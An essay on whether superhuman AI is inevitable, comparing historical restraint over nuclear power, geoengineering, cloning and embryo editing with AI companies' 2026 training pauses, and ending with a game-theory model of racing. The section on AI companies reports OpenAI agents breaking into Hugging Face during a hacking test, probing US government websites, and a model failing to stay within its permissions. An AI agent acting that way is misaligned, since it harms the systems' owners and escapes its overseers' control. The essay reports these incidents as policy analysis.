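The research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which people did resist a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three:

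| Technology | What held it back | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | Scientists and campaigners opposed experiments | Delayed research, and weak demand for actual use so far |
| Nuclear power | Some countries banned it, and others imposed costly rules | Lasting restraint in some countries but not worldwide |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Ethics boards and medical norms | Delay |

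AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth as much. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first trial to infect volunteers began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Social norms accounted for much of this restraint. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing in medicine, which could have hurt it more than any fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself. With fewer new reactors, the nuclear industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive.

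Norms can also change quickly. After a prominent climate scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

These cases are weaker evidence against Vinge than the sums suggest. AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone who could have acted would have kept much of the value. A cooler planet benefits everyone, and a company that tested its vaccine sooner might not have sold many more doses. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, but it could buy electricity from France. Vinge's argument depends on the pressure of losing to a rival if you hold back, and that pressure was absent in all three cases.

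Weapons are a closer parallel. AI Impacts gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then greatly expanded its programme. Vinge predicted this kind of cheating. But the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, did not restart it, and the secret weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. A ban that one side breaks can still be worth having if breaking it brings little advantage, but Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would bring the largest advantage of all.

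### Cloning and edited embryos

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of restraint that the group has not investigated. Human cloning is the longest-running example. In 1996 a Scottish team cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

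Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so the law can't fully explain the apparent absence of human cloning. The risk to the child would deter most doctors. Demand is also weak, because fertility treatment and donated eggs or sperm give most would-be parents another way to have children. Cloning outstanding scientists would be a crude form of augmentation, but no government is known to have tried it. States evidently don't compete for every possible advantage, especially one that would take 25 years to produce results.

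One person can break a norm, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited twins and then a third edited child. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China has since made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he has not announced a pregnancy.

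No one has confirmed another gene-edited birth since He's experiment. Restraint may explain this, but editing has also been too unreliable for most parents to want it. Better methods will show which explanation matters more. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that a Columbia University team edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than older methods caused. The work has not been peer reviewed, and Dieter Egli, who led it, says the technique isn't ready for use in pregnancies.

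### What the law allows

According to Mother Jones, every developed country bans or tightly restricts the editing of human embryos. The rules on choosing between embryos vary much more:

| Country | Choosing an embryo by its score for intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal, because no federal law limits which traits parents can select | Blocked, because Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications |
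| United Kingdom | Illegal, because clinics can test embryos only for serious conditions and a few other medical purposes | Illegal |
| Germany | Illegal, because doctors can test only for serious inherited disease or a high risk of miscarriage or stillbirth | A crime, with up to five years in prison |

The American barrier to editing embryos is a clause in the federal budget, first passed in 2015, that lapses unless Congress renews it. It does not stop private funders from paying for laboratory research on embryos.

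The British ban on selection has a gap as well. Some patients have asked their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring. This fits Vinge's argument that a ban in one country moves the business to another. But patients need time, money and a cooperative clinic to do this, so the ban probably still reduces the number of people who select embryos for intelligence.

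American companies openly sell embryo selection. D'Agostino reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $15,000 for a cycle of IVF, while Nucleus offers screening and IVF together for about $40,000. Embryo editing is at an earlier stage. Sam Altman has backed Preventive, a start-up researching it, and Nucleus's chief clinical officer co-wrote the Columbia study. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

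Mother Jones also reports that Musk stayed out of genetic optimisation because of what he called "the Hitler problem". If fear for his reputation can deter someone as rich and as fond of controversy as Musk, the norm still has some force, although it has not deterred the other investors.

### AI companies in 2026

Competition is much stronger in AI, where a better model can earn money within weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, a policy that follows Vinge's argument about competition.

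Then the companies began to pause training anyway. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. Altman said the company paused because the models' abilities were improving faster than its means of keeping them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

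The slowdown was short, and not every company joined it. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it started its largest planned training run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic, however, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

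On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

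Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests.

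The American government has declined to impose a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) reported the president's promise on 29 September. The same day he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

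People who think superhuman AI is inevitable can point out that the August pause lasted only weeks and that competitors kept going. Anthropic and Google unveiled new models in late September. In the earlier calculation, removing one of ten laboratories lengthens the median wait only from 3.4 to 3.8 years. The companies also want to continue. Altman presented the August pause as a way to make advanced AI safe enough to release widely.

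Their opponents can answer that a company under intense commercial pressure stopped training twice and held back a product, though no law required it to. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and doing so requires enormous data centres. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to transfer better if AI needs large, easily tracked facilities, but warns that inspectors might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. It also notes that a single dangerous system might threaten the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

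So far these are delays. A few weeks of voluntary pauses can't show whether an international agreement would last, because nobody has tried one.

### How believing in inevitability can help bring it about

If people believe that nobody can stop a technology, fewer of them will try. According to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, proposals to contain advanced AI have received little attention, often because people assume that competition would defeat them. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls the inevitability argument misleading and traces it to an older view that technology follows its own course whatever people choose.

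Some people who make the argument profit from it. Goldsmith (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling it "unquestionable" that AI would affect every job immediately. A manager who believes this has a reason to buy AI systems now, and most of them run on Nvidia's chips.

Moore's law, the trend behind Vinge's date, was partly a prediction that people worked to fulfil. From the 1990s the chip industry published joint roadmaps listing what its suppliers had to achieve for the doubling to continue. Each company invested assuming the others would keep up, and for many years they did.

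A simple model shows when such beliefs matter. Two companies each decide whether to build a dangerous system or hold back. Suppose each values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

If a company thinks its rival will build the system with probability q, holding back is worth 4(1 − q) on average and building is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. Holding back is therefore better when q is below one third. Both companies do best if neither builds, but if each is convinced that the other will, both build. The outcome then looks inevitable, even though different beliefs would have prevented it.

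Now suppose being the only one to build is worth 5 instead of 3. Building is then better whatever the rival does, and reassurance alone won't help. Vinge's argument assumes the race for superhuman intelligence is like this. A treaty could still change the outcome if it penalized building by more than 2 and inspectors could detect violations.

Amodei and Altman both say they would slow down if others did, which suggests that their companies see the race more like the first case. Saying so doesn't bind them, and each has an interest in slowing the other. But if independent evaluators working inside each company could confirm what it was building, its rivals would no longer have to guess.
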